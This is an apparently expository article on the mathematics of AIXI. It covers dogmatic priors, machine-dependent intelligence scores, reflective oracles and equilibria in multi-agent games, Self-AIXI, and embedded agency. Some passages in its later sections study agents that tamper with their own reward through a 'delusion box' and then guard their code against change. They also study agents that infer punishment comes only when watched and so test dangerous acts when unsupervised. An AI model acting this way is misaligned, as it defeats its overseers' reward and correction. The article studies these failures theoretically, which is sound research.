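$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\sum_{s}2^{-m}\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}\oplus s)=\sum_{s}2^{-m}\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,s)$$

The second equality holds because $a\oplus s$ runs through all strings of $m$ bits as $s$ does. The right-hand side does not contain the agent's actions, so the percepts it expects do not depend on what it does. It cannot learn to undo the swaps, because each extra bit affects only one step and provides no information about the others. So every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. For more than two actions, the machine can arrange them in a circle and shift each one by a random number of places.

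This prior does less damage than the dogmatic one. It works only for the lifetime it was designed for, since actions after step $m$ have their normal effects. Leike and Hutter consider its machine unnatural, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. They compare the problem to one in sequence prediction, where the limit of $K$ wrong guesses still allows every one of the first $m$ bits to be guessed wrong if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than $m$ bits.

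### Intelligence scores on different machines

The same constructions affect a proposed definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for a measure that would apply to machines as well as to humans or even dogs. They started from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a weighted average. In the notation of Leike and Hutter, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

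$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

where the values are those at the first step. Legg and Hutter used weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and included only computable probability distributions. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, because it maximises this same average, and *From AGI to ASI* still presents it as the upper bound of the measure.

All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment in the class always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives a reward of 0. An agent that minimises its expected reward under ξ gets the lowest score. Scoring that low is as difficult as scoring high, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other.

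AIXI gets the top score only if it and the measure use the same machine. In the two-door example, the AIXI that goes left scores 2/3, but it scores 1/3 if the measure uses a machine that swaps the weights of L and R.

The scores can be much further apart. In one environment, a given AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Combining this environment, at weight 0.99, with the ordinary mixture, at weight 0.01, gives another universal mixture. The given AIXI scores at most 0.01 on it, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

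AIXI can also score badly if the measure stays fixed and AIXI's prior changes. No program can compute the policy with the lowest score, but a program can store that policy's early actions in a lookup table. Discounting means that later steps add little to the score, so with a long enough table this computable policy scores almost as low. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow it. AIXI with a prior defined by one universal machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure defined by another.

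Conversely, any computable policy π can score close to the maximum. On the machine whose dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow π, AIXI has the top score and π does almost as well. Leike and Hutter note that on some machine, "do nothing" scores within ε of the maximum. The maximum itself may be low, because the dogmatic prior reduces the reward for deviating from π without increasing the reward for following it.

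Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because both depend on the choice of machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that this points to a wider problem: any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective, because performance also depends on whatever interprets the software. The theorem supports a narrower claim about policies, meaning the actions that come out after any interpretation. A fixed policy's value in a single environment doesn't depend on which machine measures complexity, but its average value over environments does, because the machine supplies the weights.

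### Four bits away from an ordinary machine

An obvious objection is that nobody would build AIXI on such a machine. To test this objection, we need a way to recognise unnatural machines, and one candidate is translator length. Hutter had suggested choosing a machine that needs only a short translator on some reference machine, and Leike and Hutter also consider the reverse requirement. Either requirement might exclude machines on which strange and complicated environments have very short programs.

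Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for the translators. $U$ is the ordinary machine, and $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on itself. Entries in the last column are up to a constant. The last row comes from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

| Machine | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on it | Extra bits to run its programs on the ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
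| Indifference prior | $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ |
| Gödel prior | 0 | $K(U)+K(\text{Peano arithmetic})$ |

The test excludes the indifference prior. For an agent that lives for $2^{32}$ steps, ordinary programs would be about 4.3 billion bits longer on that prior's machine, which is more than any reasonable limit would allow.

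The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. If ε is 0.1, ordinary programs are only 4 bits longer on its machine. Such a machine could read the first four bits of a program and pass the rest to the ordinary machine. If the four bits are all 0, it changes nothing. For the other fifteen combinations, it also compares the agent's actions with π and outputs only zero rewards after the first deviation. The ordinary mixture then has 1/16 of the weight, so a deviation is worth at most about 0.06.

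This machine has the same structure as the construction in a later version of the proof, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. There, every environment has a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates from π, then gives reward 0 forever. The twins have a total weight of $1-\varepsilon$, and the original environments have ε. The earlier proof needed the class to contain the whole mixture, because ν copies it. With separate twins, the result also covers classes that do not contain their own mixture.

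The machines U and V in the earlier comparison were 1,000 bits apart, and translators between real programming languages are often longer than that. A length limit strict enough to exclude a 4-bit translator would therefore exclude nearly everything else. Even when ε is one in a million, the translator is only 20 bits long.

The opposite direction is more promising, because a translator that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine has to contain π. If π is long and arbitrary, the translator must be long too. But "do nothing" and "always choose Left" have very short programs, so the translators between their dogmatic machines and the ordinary machine are short in both directions. Leike and Hutter also object that any limit on translators only moves the problem, since somebody still has to choose the reference machine.

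The Gödel prior shows that even a translator of zero bits does not protect one particular agent, AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that Hutter designed. AIXItl acts only on policies that it has proved never overestimate their own value. While running each program, the Gödel machine also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it ever found one, it would output an impossibly high value of 2, and every policy would fail the check.

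If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one. But verifying any policy would require a proof that the search never succeeds, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore cannot verify any policy and has none to act on.

In sequence prediction, a 4-bit translator between two machines adds at most 4 bits of log loss. An equivalent theorem for AIXI would have to limit the reward it loses from a change of machine when the translator is short. The dogmatic prior rules out any useful theorem of this kind. With a 4-bit translator, AIXI can be stuck with a policy that earns slightly more than 0.1 reward per step while another action would give 1 per step forever. It then loses almost 0.9 per step, and this loss never shrinks.

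### What to expect from an ordinary machine

The theorem proves that bad machines exist and can be close to good ones, but not that AIXI would behave this way on a machine nobody had designed for the purpose. In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter suspects that the problem arises only with a specially designed language. Another shares this suspicion but points out that it is not a proof.

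A rough calculation supports the instinct. On an ordinary machine, a program for the dogmatic environment has to specify π and the punishment as well as the environment it copies. If this takes 30 extra bits, the dogmatic environment has about a billionth of the weight of the mixture it copies, so the possible punishment lowers the value of a deviation by about a billionth. A program of nearly the same length gives reward 1 forever after a deviation instead of 0, which roughly offsets even that reduction. The two no longer offset each other on the dogmatic machine, because the punishing environment has a much shorter program there than the rewarding one. However, the calculation covers only one pair of the infinitely many environments in the mixture. Even without dogmatic weights, AIXI eventually explores too little on every machine.

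In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness turned the Legg-Hutter measure into a practical test. For environments, they used random programs from a simple universal machine based on BF, a minimal programming language. They accept that problematic machines exist and credit Bill Hibbard with raising the issue in 2009. The test gave sensible results on the first and only machine they tried, and minor changes to that machine made no qualitative difference. They call this one data point. It is encouraging for the measure, but a random sample will almost never include an environment with a billionth of the weight, and the experiment did not examine how an agent that plans with the full mixture would act.

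Another approach is to require the machine to have a mathematical property that excludes the bad cases. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls such properties "elusive" and proposes symmetry conditions as candidates. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric prior under which a policy that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to get this score is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The mirror image of hell is heaven, so this might seem to cancel the threat.

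The threat of zero reward can keep AIXI obeying a rule even when the prior gives equal weight to an environment that rewards disobedience. Suppose the prior splits nearly all its weight equally between two environments. The first gives 0.6 for Left at every step and 0 forever after the first Right. The second gives 0.4 for Left and 1 forever after the first Right. Choosing Right immediately is worth about 0.5. A patient AIXI instead chooses Left once to learn which environment it is in, then stays with Left if it gets 0.6 and switches to Right if it gets 0.4, a plan worth about 0.8. If the true environment gives 0.6 for Left and would safely give 1 for Right, the first reward rules out the second environment, and AIXI stays with Left because it expects 0 forever after Right.

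Forced exploration would avoid the need for a perfect machine. A commenter in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls to make it try different actions. In most worlds, a single forced deviation from π would rule out the dogmatic environment. Another commenter objects that the operator cannot know when the agent has explored enough. For example, the prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no training phase would test that.

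Similarly, the dogmatic environment can avoid detection by copying the ordinary mixture for the first $T$ steps, whatever the agent does, and punishing deviations from π only after that. A learning phase that ends before step $T$ produces no evidence against this environment. The delay adds little to the program, which only has to include $T$, and about 20 bits can specify any number up to a million.

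## Two AIXI agents playing each other

The dogmatic prior misleads an agent even though the true environment is in its class. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not in the class. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails at every step. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the choices agree, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Each player's environment consists of the rules of the game and the other player.

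Each agent's true environment therefore has to reproduce what an AIXI would do, and no environment in AIXI's class can do that. A program can approximate the mixture ξ from below, but AIXI chooses between actions by comparing their values, which depend on ratios of mixture probabilities. These ratios can rise or fall as the approximation improves, so the program's estimate of which action is better may keep changing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that accepts any action within ε of the best one is. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as harder to compute than the environments it considers.

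Neither agent's prior then gives positive weight to the true environment, a condition called a grain of truth. Without it, the theorems showing that ξ's predictions converge to the truth no longer apply, and neither does on-policy convergence. The mixture still has a weaker guarantee, that its log loss exceeds that of any source in the class by at most a constant. A fair coin is in the class, so each agent predicts the other at least almost as well as if it assumed coin flips, but this does not determine how the two would play.

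### Learning to play against a learner

In 1993, before AIXI existed, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem for players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own rewards and sees what the others chose after every round. It starts with a prior over the policies the others might follow and acts to maximise its expected reward. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior gives positive weight to the policies the others actually follow, play comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own.

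In a single round of matching pennies, the only exact equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. If the mismatcher chose heads with probability 0.6, the matcher could win with probability 0.6 by choosing heads. Players who choose deterministically can't both predict each other correctly. Suppose each cares only about its next reward and is certain what the other will do. The matcher copies the choice it predicts, and the mismatcher does the opposite. If both predictions were right, the two choices would have to be both the same and different.

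The grain of truth is easy to get with a small class of policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let the class contain the policies that cooperate until a fixed step (possibly infinite) or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A patient player who is sure that the other will first defect at step 10 does best to defect at step 9, where it gets 3 instead of 2. That policy is also in the class, as is the best policy under any other prior over the class. Two such players end up cooperating forever or defecting forever.

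Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this arrangement breaks when tit-for-tat is added to the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last action, so a player who may be facing it can gain by being the first to cooperate again after both have defected. No policy in the enlarged class does this.

Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we add agent 1's best policy to the class that agent 2 considers. This changes agent 2's mixture, so agent 2's own best policy may change to one that agent 1 does not consider. Adding that policy changes agent 1's mixture, and so on. To solve the problem, a class must already contain the best policies of agents who use it as their hypothesis class. The class of all policies would contain them, but it is too large for any prior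 to give every member a positive weight.

Two later results suggested that no large class would work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe both. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in games such as matching pennies, no class of policies can have all four of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
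- The class contains simple variations of its members, such as a policy with heads and tails swapped.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.
- Every random policy in the class has a deterministic stand-in, also in the class, that takes only actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.

The last property causes trouble in matching pennies because an opponent who has learned to predict a deterministic policy beats it every time.

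In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that after adding small random amounts to the rewards, the players almost never learn to predict each other. A player that maximises its expected reward has a reason to randomise only if both actions have exactly the same value. If matching on heads brings 0.99 instead of 1, a matcher that cares only about the next round is indifferent only if it expects heads with probability exactly 100/199. Random changes to the rewards give such a tie probability zero. Without a tie, each player acts deterministically, and two deterministic players can't both predict each other.

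### A query about a machine that can make the same query

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can settle. An oracle ordinarily answers questions only about machines that do not use it. Questions about machines that use it require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which avoid this regress by answering questions about machines that may consult the same oracle.

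Each query names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. The machine can toss coins, so its output may be random. The query asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability above $p$, and the oracle follows three rules:

- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$, the oracle answers 0.
- In all other cases it may give either answer or choose between them at random.

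Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always answered 1 (yes) would be wrong because the machine would always output 0, and one that always answered 0 (no) would be wrong because the machine would always output 1.

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ is above 1/2, the first rule requires $q=1$, which makes $1-q$ zero. If $1-q$ is below 1/2, the second rule requires $q=0$, which makes $1-q$ one. So $q$ must be 1/2, and the third rule allows this because it lets the oracle randomise when the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. With a threshold of 0.7, the same argument gives $q=0.3$.

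A machine can estimate another machine's probability to any accuracy by repeating the query with different thresholds and halving the interval each time, but it can never confirm that the probability exactly equals a threshold. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the random answers prevent this exact knowledge and therefore the contradiction.

The third rule also covers machines that may never produce an output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but the rule does not constrain its answers in between. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle picks one number in that range, say 0.4, and answers as if the machine output 1 with that probability. This divides the 0.2 probability of running forever between the two outputs, so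 the semimeasure becomes an ordinary probability distribution.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one, but Leike and colleagues found a construction. At stage $k$, their procedure assigns approximate answers to the first $k$ queries, runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps, and checks whether the answers are consistent with the outputs. If they are, it extends the list to the next query with finer probabilities. If no extension works, it revises an earlier answer. It revises each stage only finitely often, so every answer converges, though nobody can tell how close an answer is to its limit at a given stage. The resulting oracle is limit-computable, and it follows that reflective oracles cannot decide in general whether a program halts.

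### An agent in its own hypothesis class

Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used these oracles in 2015 to define reflective AIXI. Like AIXI, the agent plans with a mixture over a class of environments, in this case those that machines with access to a reflective oracle can generate. The oracle fills in missing probabilities, so the mixture itself belongs to the class.

The agent's policy must belong there as well. Computing the values of two actions to high accuracy is not enough to choose between them, because no accuracy can establish that they are exactly equal. Leike and colleagues use the oracle for this step. They construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

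$$\tfrac12\left[V^{*}(h\alpha)-V^{*}(h\beta)+1\right]$$

where $V^{*}(h\alpha)$ is the value of taking action α after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If α is worth 0.63 and β is worth 0.60, the probability is 0.515, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may randomise, and either action is optimal.

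The policy is therefore computable with the oracle, and other agents of the same kind can include it in their priors. Leike and colleagues prove this for every lower semicomputable prior over the class. The class also contains all computable policies, so it is far larger than the family of policies that solved the prisoner's dilemma.

Nachbar's theorem does not exclude this class, because some random policies in it cannot be replaced by a deterministic policy from the class. Wyeth and colleagues describe a random policy that goes through a list of all machines. At step $t$, it uses the oracle to find what machine $t$ would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at the step matching its position, it takes an action to which the random policy gives probability zero.

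Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. It requires changing the rewards by arbitrary real numbers, and most real numbers are not computable even with the oracle. The oracle's freedom to fill in missing probabilities also lets it influence the mixture enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. The coin flips in matching pennies can then come from the oracle, even though neither player prefers to act at random.

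The players must all use the same reflective oracle, however, and there are many. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Sharing an oracle in effect fixes in advance which of many consistent sets of mutual expectations the players have. The problem is still not trivial, because the players must learn which policies the others follow, but the assumption builds in part of what one might have hoped to explain. An ordinary computable opponent doesn't need an oracle, because the agent's class already includes it.

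Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Because its oracle is limit-computable, a program can approximate the agent's behaviour ever more closely, which is a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. In their view, the serious limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

### What converges, and for which agents

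The guarantees depend on what the agents know about the game and how they choose their actions. All four results in the table assume that the agents share a reflective oracle.

| Agents | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planners | The game and each other's policies | Policies that form a Nash equilibrium exist for every computable game |
| Bayesian agents | The game, which repeats forever with visible actions | Play becomes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1 |
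| Bayesian agents | Neither the game nor the policies | No guarantee of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Agents that use Thompson sampling | Neither the game nor the policies | At late steps, each is playing within ε of its best response with probability approaching 1 |

The second row gives the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Leike and colleagues claimed this result in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues report that the earlier paper neither proved it nor constructed the class of policies it needs. They supply both the proof and the class, and they drop the earlier requirement that each player know the other is Bayesian. In repeated matching pennies, if the players discount the future so heavily that little beyond the next reward counts, both end up choosing heads with probability about 1/2. The theorem concerns the course of play and does not require correct beliefs about situations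 that never arise.

An AIXI dropped into an unknown world corresponds to the third row. Leike and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with dogmatic priors, in which the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three and the mismatcher wins one. Each could win every round, the matcher by always playing heads and the mismatcher by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a possible dogmatic prior that keeps it to its current policy. Both agents have a grain of truth, so this is the same failure that a single AIXI can suffer.

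Thompson sampling avoids this because its random choices eventually test such beliefs. The theorem for unknown games, first proved by Leike and colleagues, covers any computable game, even if the players do not initially know that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues say their version requires prior weights that sum to exactly 1. The usual weights of $2^{-K}$ sum to less than 1, so sampling from them could fail to return an environment.

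An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may settle on permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is also a Nash equilibrium. Whether they do depends on their priors and on chance.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent in 2023, Self-AIXI, that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a second mixture, written ζ, over the policies it might be following, and updates it on its own actions. At each step, it takes the action

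$$a_t=\arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_t a)$$

This is the action with the highest expected reward if the agent takes it now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI searches for improvements only in its next action and relies on its self-model, ζ, to predict its later actions. If those improvements follow a pattern, ζ can learn to predict them, which also improves the predicted future behaviour. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, similarly learns to predict the moves that its own search selects.

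The earlier example with the actions Left and Right shows how the method can fail. With four steps remaining, AIXI tries Right and repeats it if it succeeds, a plan worth about 2.53. Suppose that ζ assigns probability close to 1 to the agent choosing Left at every later step, whatever happens. Trying Right is then worth about 1/3 for the first step and 1.8 for three steps of Left, or 2.13 in total, compared with 2.4 for Left throughout. Self-AIXI therefore chooses Left, and its self-model appears correct. If it chose Right and received 1, it would choose Right again, contrary to the prediction, but it never tries Right and so never discovers the error.

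Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. One condition is that the class covered by ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but they did not construct such a class. This is the grain-of-truth problem for a single agent, and Wyeth and colleagues solve it by giving both mixtures access to the same reflective oracle. Another condition concerns the agent's predictions after actions it does not normally take, the kind that goes wrong with Left and Right. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

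*A Model-Free Universal AI* avoids the unproved assumptions by changing the agent so that, with a small fixed probability, it takes a random action instead of the one it considers best. In the example, this agent would sooner or later try Right and discover its mistake. Its value eventually comes within ε of the best possible, but it would also press the possibly fatal button.

### One prior over the agent and its world

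Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as unrelated, so it learns nothing about one from the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the separate mixtures over policies and environments with one mixture over universes. Each universe assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. Its weight depends on the length of the shortest program for the whole universe, and the agent updates the weights after each of its actions and percepts.

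Suppose the agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe and the rules of a game take 50. If the opponent follows the same policy, separate priors need 100 bits for the agent and 150 for the environment, 250 in total. A program for the whole universe can describe the policy once and use it twice. If the instruction to reuse it takes 10 bits, the total is 160, and this universe gets about $2^{90}$ times as much weight as it would under separate priors. In this framework, the logarithm of this ratio is the degree of functional similarity, here 90 bits. The simplicity prior therefore gives more weight to worlds in which agents resemble each other, as they might if they were copies of one AI model or had found similar solutions to the same problem.

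In this example, the upper limit on the agent's total log loss also falls by 90 bits, from 250 to 160, though the actual losses may differ by less or not at all. The joint mixture may learn more slowly than the separate mixtures in universes where agents are less alike than is likely under the prior, but its predictions are never worse on average over all universes, weighted by the prior.

The joint prior can change what an agent does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier rewards, suppose the agent gives probability $s$ to its opponent being an exact copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise the opponent cooperates with probability $c$, whatever the agent does. The expected rewards are

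$$\text{cooperate: } 2s+2c(1-s)\qquad\text{defect: } s+(1+2c)(1-s)$$

Cooperating is worth $2s-1$ more than defecting, so it is better whenever $s$ is above 1/2, for any value of $c$. At $s=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 1.1. When the agent considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like it cooperate, and so expects the opponent to cooperate too. AIXI updates its weights only on percepts, so it expects the same behaviour from its opponent whatever it does, and defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

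Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence in this way. Its rival, causal decision theory, counts only an action's effects, and an agent's decision does not cause its copy's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential rule partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate the same sort of conditional probability. Those are reasons to study such agents, but a defender of causal decision theory could accept both and still consider defection rational.

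In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy while everyone else's policy stays the same. This definition leaves out the possibility that similar agents would change together, so the framework defines two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are related to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given the similarities that actually exist, with one agreed method for deciding what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

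In repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within ε. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. If the agents do not know how rewards arise or cannot see everything the others do, they converge to a weaker, correlated form of subjective equilibrium. To provide the grain of truth, the framework either extends reflective oracles to whole universes or uses a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. The paper proves that this inductor exists. Joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's original mixture to actions and percepts together, has no such guarantee.

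A subjective equilibrium can rest on a belief that the agents never test. Suppose two agents cooperate in every round because each thinks the other would defect whenever it defected itself. Their predictions about what they see are correct, but neither ever defects, so neither learns whether the other would respond that way. If one of them would in fact have cooperated regardless, the other could have earned 3 per round instead of 2 by defecting.

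## An agent that its environment can damage or stop

An AIXI in the physical world would have to run on a machine that its surroundings could break. AIXI's model of the world cannot represent such an event. Every program in the mixture takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts, but the actions come from the maxima in the formula, which no program can alter. AIXI therefore plans as if it will always survive to choose the best action at the next step.

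Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an agent like AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, and nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. They call such agents dualistic and contrast them with embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on. Unlike AIXI, an embedded agent has no fixed boundary across which inputs and outputs pass, is smaller than its world, is made of the same kind of parts as that world, and can examine or change its own parts.

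### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, predicted that AIXI and its computable version AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. *Anvil Problem*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes his reason, which is that neither agent can conceive of an outside event that changes the structure of its own computations.

AIXI is not computable, so no program in its class can contain a machine that runs it, but AIXI can avoid the anvil without a model of its machine. It only needs to give enough weight to programs that predict bad percepts after the anvil lands. Its class includes a program that from then on outputs a reward of 0 forever, whatever AIXI does. Under that program, the anvil is another trap, like the wrong one of two doors.

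Whether AIXI drops the anvil then depends on program lengths, as it did with the button that might be fatal. The anvil adds a third possibility, that dropping it changes nothing. The program for that may well be the shortest, but it predicts the same reward either way, so the decision still depends on the lucky and fatal programs. Suppose the agent has been getting a reward of 0.6 per step, and every reward after the anvil drops would be 1 under the lucky program and 0 under the fatal one. AIXI drops the anvil if the fatal program is at least one bit longer than the lucky one. The agent's history contains no anvils, so it offers no evidence on which of the two is true.

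Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that the fatal program will be too long. In the article's dialogue, an invented defender of AIXI called Xia proposes adding programs that halt. Bensinger replies that the simplest program that fits an uninterrupted series of percepts will not halt, because halting takes an extra instruction and nothing in the series requires it. He compares predicting the end of the series to predicting the word "pineapple" after a run of numbers. This is a good argument that AIXI will assign death a lower probability than an ordinary next percept. It does not settle what AIXI will do, because that depends on whether the program that predicts death is shorter than the one that predicts a sudden windfall after the anvil, and neither event has a precedent in the series.

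### What training can teach

Xia's main reply is that experience can supply the missing evidence. The trainers could lower the reward a little as AIXI begins to lift the anvil, and a little more as the anvil rises. They could give AIXI a scanner that reads its own transistors. They could also damage it slightly under supervision, for example by holding a magnet to one fuse so that AIXI observes its right arm slowing down. After enough of this, every short program that fits the history would include the rule "damage to that box makes things worse", and a program that predicts fatal damage would only have to extend that rule to heavier damage.

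In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter expects something similar and thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its hand holding a pen and the words it writes. It would model its hardware from such observations, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

Another commenter imagines one AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities, all sharing their data. If someone destroys the machine in one city, the agent can no longer observe or act there. It can learn this by ordinary induction and come to protect the machines that remain. This seems right until only one machine is left, because the agent has never observed what follows the loss of its last machine.

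Bensinger gives several reasons why training would not be enough. Trainers can punish only the dangers that they recognise. Their punishments are small and temporary, whereas a fall from a cliff would end all future reward, so AIXI may still jump to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom. AIXI may also learn nothing from some experiments, because if the trainers damage its memory, it may not remember the damage.

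His best objection is that AIXI would notice a hand moving towards the punishment button before each punishment, and a short program can predict punishments from the hand alone. That program implies that the cliff edge is harmless when nobody is watching. Left unsupervised, AIXI could test this by walking towards the edge, and the program's predictions would be correct at every step until AIXI went over.

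Much of this applies to any learner. One commenter says his children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger replies that no prior can prevent mistakes caused by too little data, but that other mistakes come from a bad prior, and he thinks AIXI makes both kinds.

The criticism that the prior is bad led to a dispute in the comments about program lengths. One commenter argued that a program in which AIXI survives the anvil needs extra bits, because it has to make an exception to the laws of physics for the part of the universe that carries out AIXI's computations. Another replied that every program in the mixture already has to single out that part, since the actions enter and the percepts come out there.

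A program could simulate the physics of the whole room, feed in the agent's actions as voltages on certain wires, and read the percepts from certain memory cells. If a simulated anvil crushes the wires and memory cells, the actions stop having any effect, without the program needing an extra instruction. But the program goes on reading percepts from the place where the memory cells used to be. The reward it reads there could be high or low, because it depends on details of the reading rule that the earlier history never tested.

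### Putting the agent inside the program

A more thorough answer lets the environment act on the agent directly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own inputs through what they call a delusion box. The environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, which they call mortality. They compare agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can show itself the highest reward at every step. After that, only a change to its code threatens its reward, so it has a strong reason to protect that code and little reason to do anything else.

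In their later paper "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", Orseau and Ring describe several degrees of embedding. At the most extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The machine can overwrite those bits like any others, so the model can represent an anvil destroying the agent without special treatment. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

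They examine a much smaller change, joint AIXI, which drops the distinction between actions and percepts when it predicts. Write $M$ for Solomonoff's mixture, applied to strings in which actions and percepts alternate. After the history $h$ and the action $a$, joint AIXI gives the percept $e$ the probability

$$M(e\mid ha)=\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

It then plans as AIXI does, with these probabilities in place of ξ. A hypothesis now predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and loses weight when it predicts either badly. One program can describe a universe that contains the agent's machine, the anvil and everything else.

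An agent that predicts its own actions may be unable to evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill that is already certain it will take the five. To find the value of taking the ten, it would have to divide by the probability of taking it, which is zero. Joint AIXI avoids this particular problem because $M$ gives every finite string a positive probability.

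A less obvious weakness of the formula is that joint AIXI can represent its own destruction and still leave it out of its plans. Calculating $M(e\mid ha)$ assumes that the agent takes the action $a$, which eliminates every program that stops before producing $a$. Suppose the anvil lands just after one percept and before the next action. When joint AIXI works out what it would do next, the programs in which it no longer exists are eliminated, and the remaining ones predict a normal future, so the anvil seems to do no harm. The loss would count if the anvil landed after the action and before the percept.

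### Failing to predict an echo

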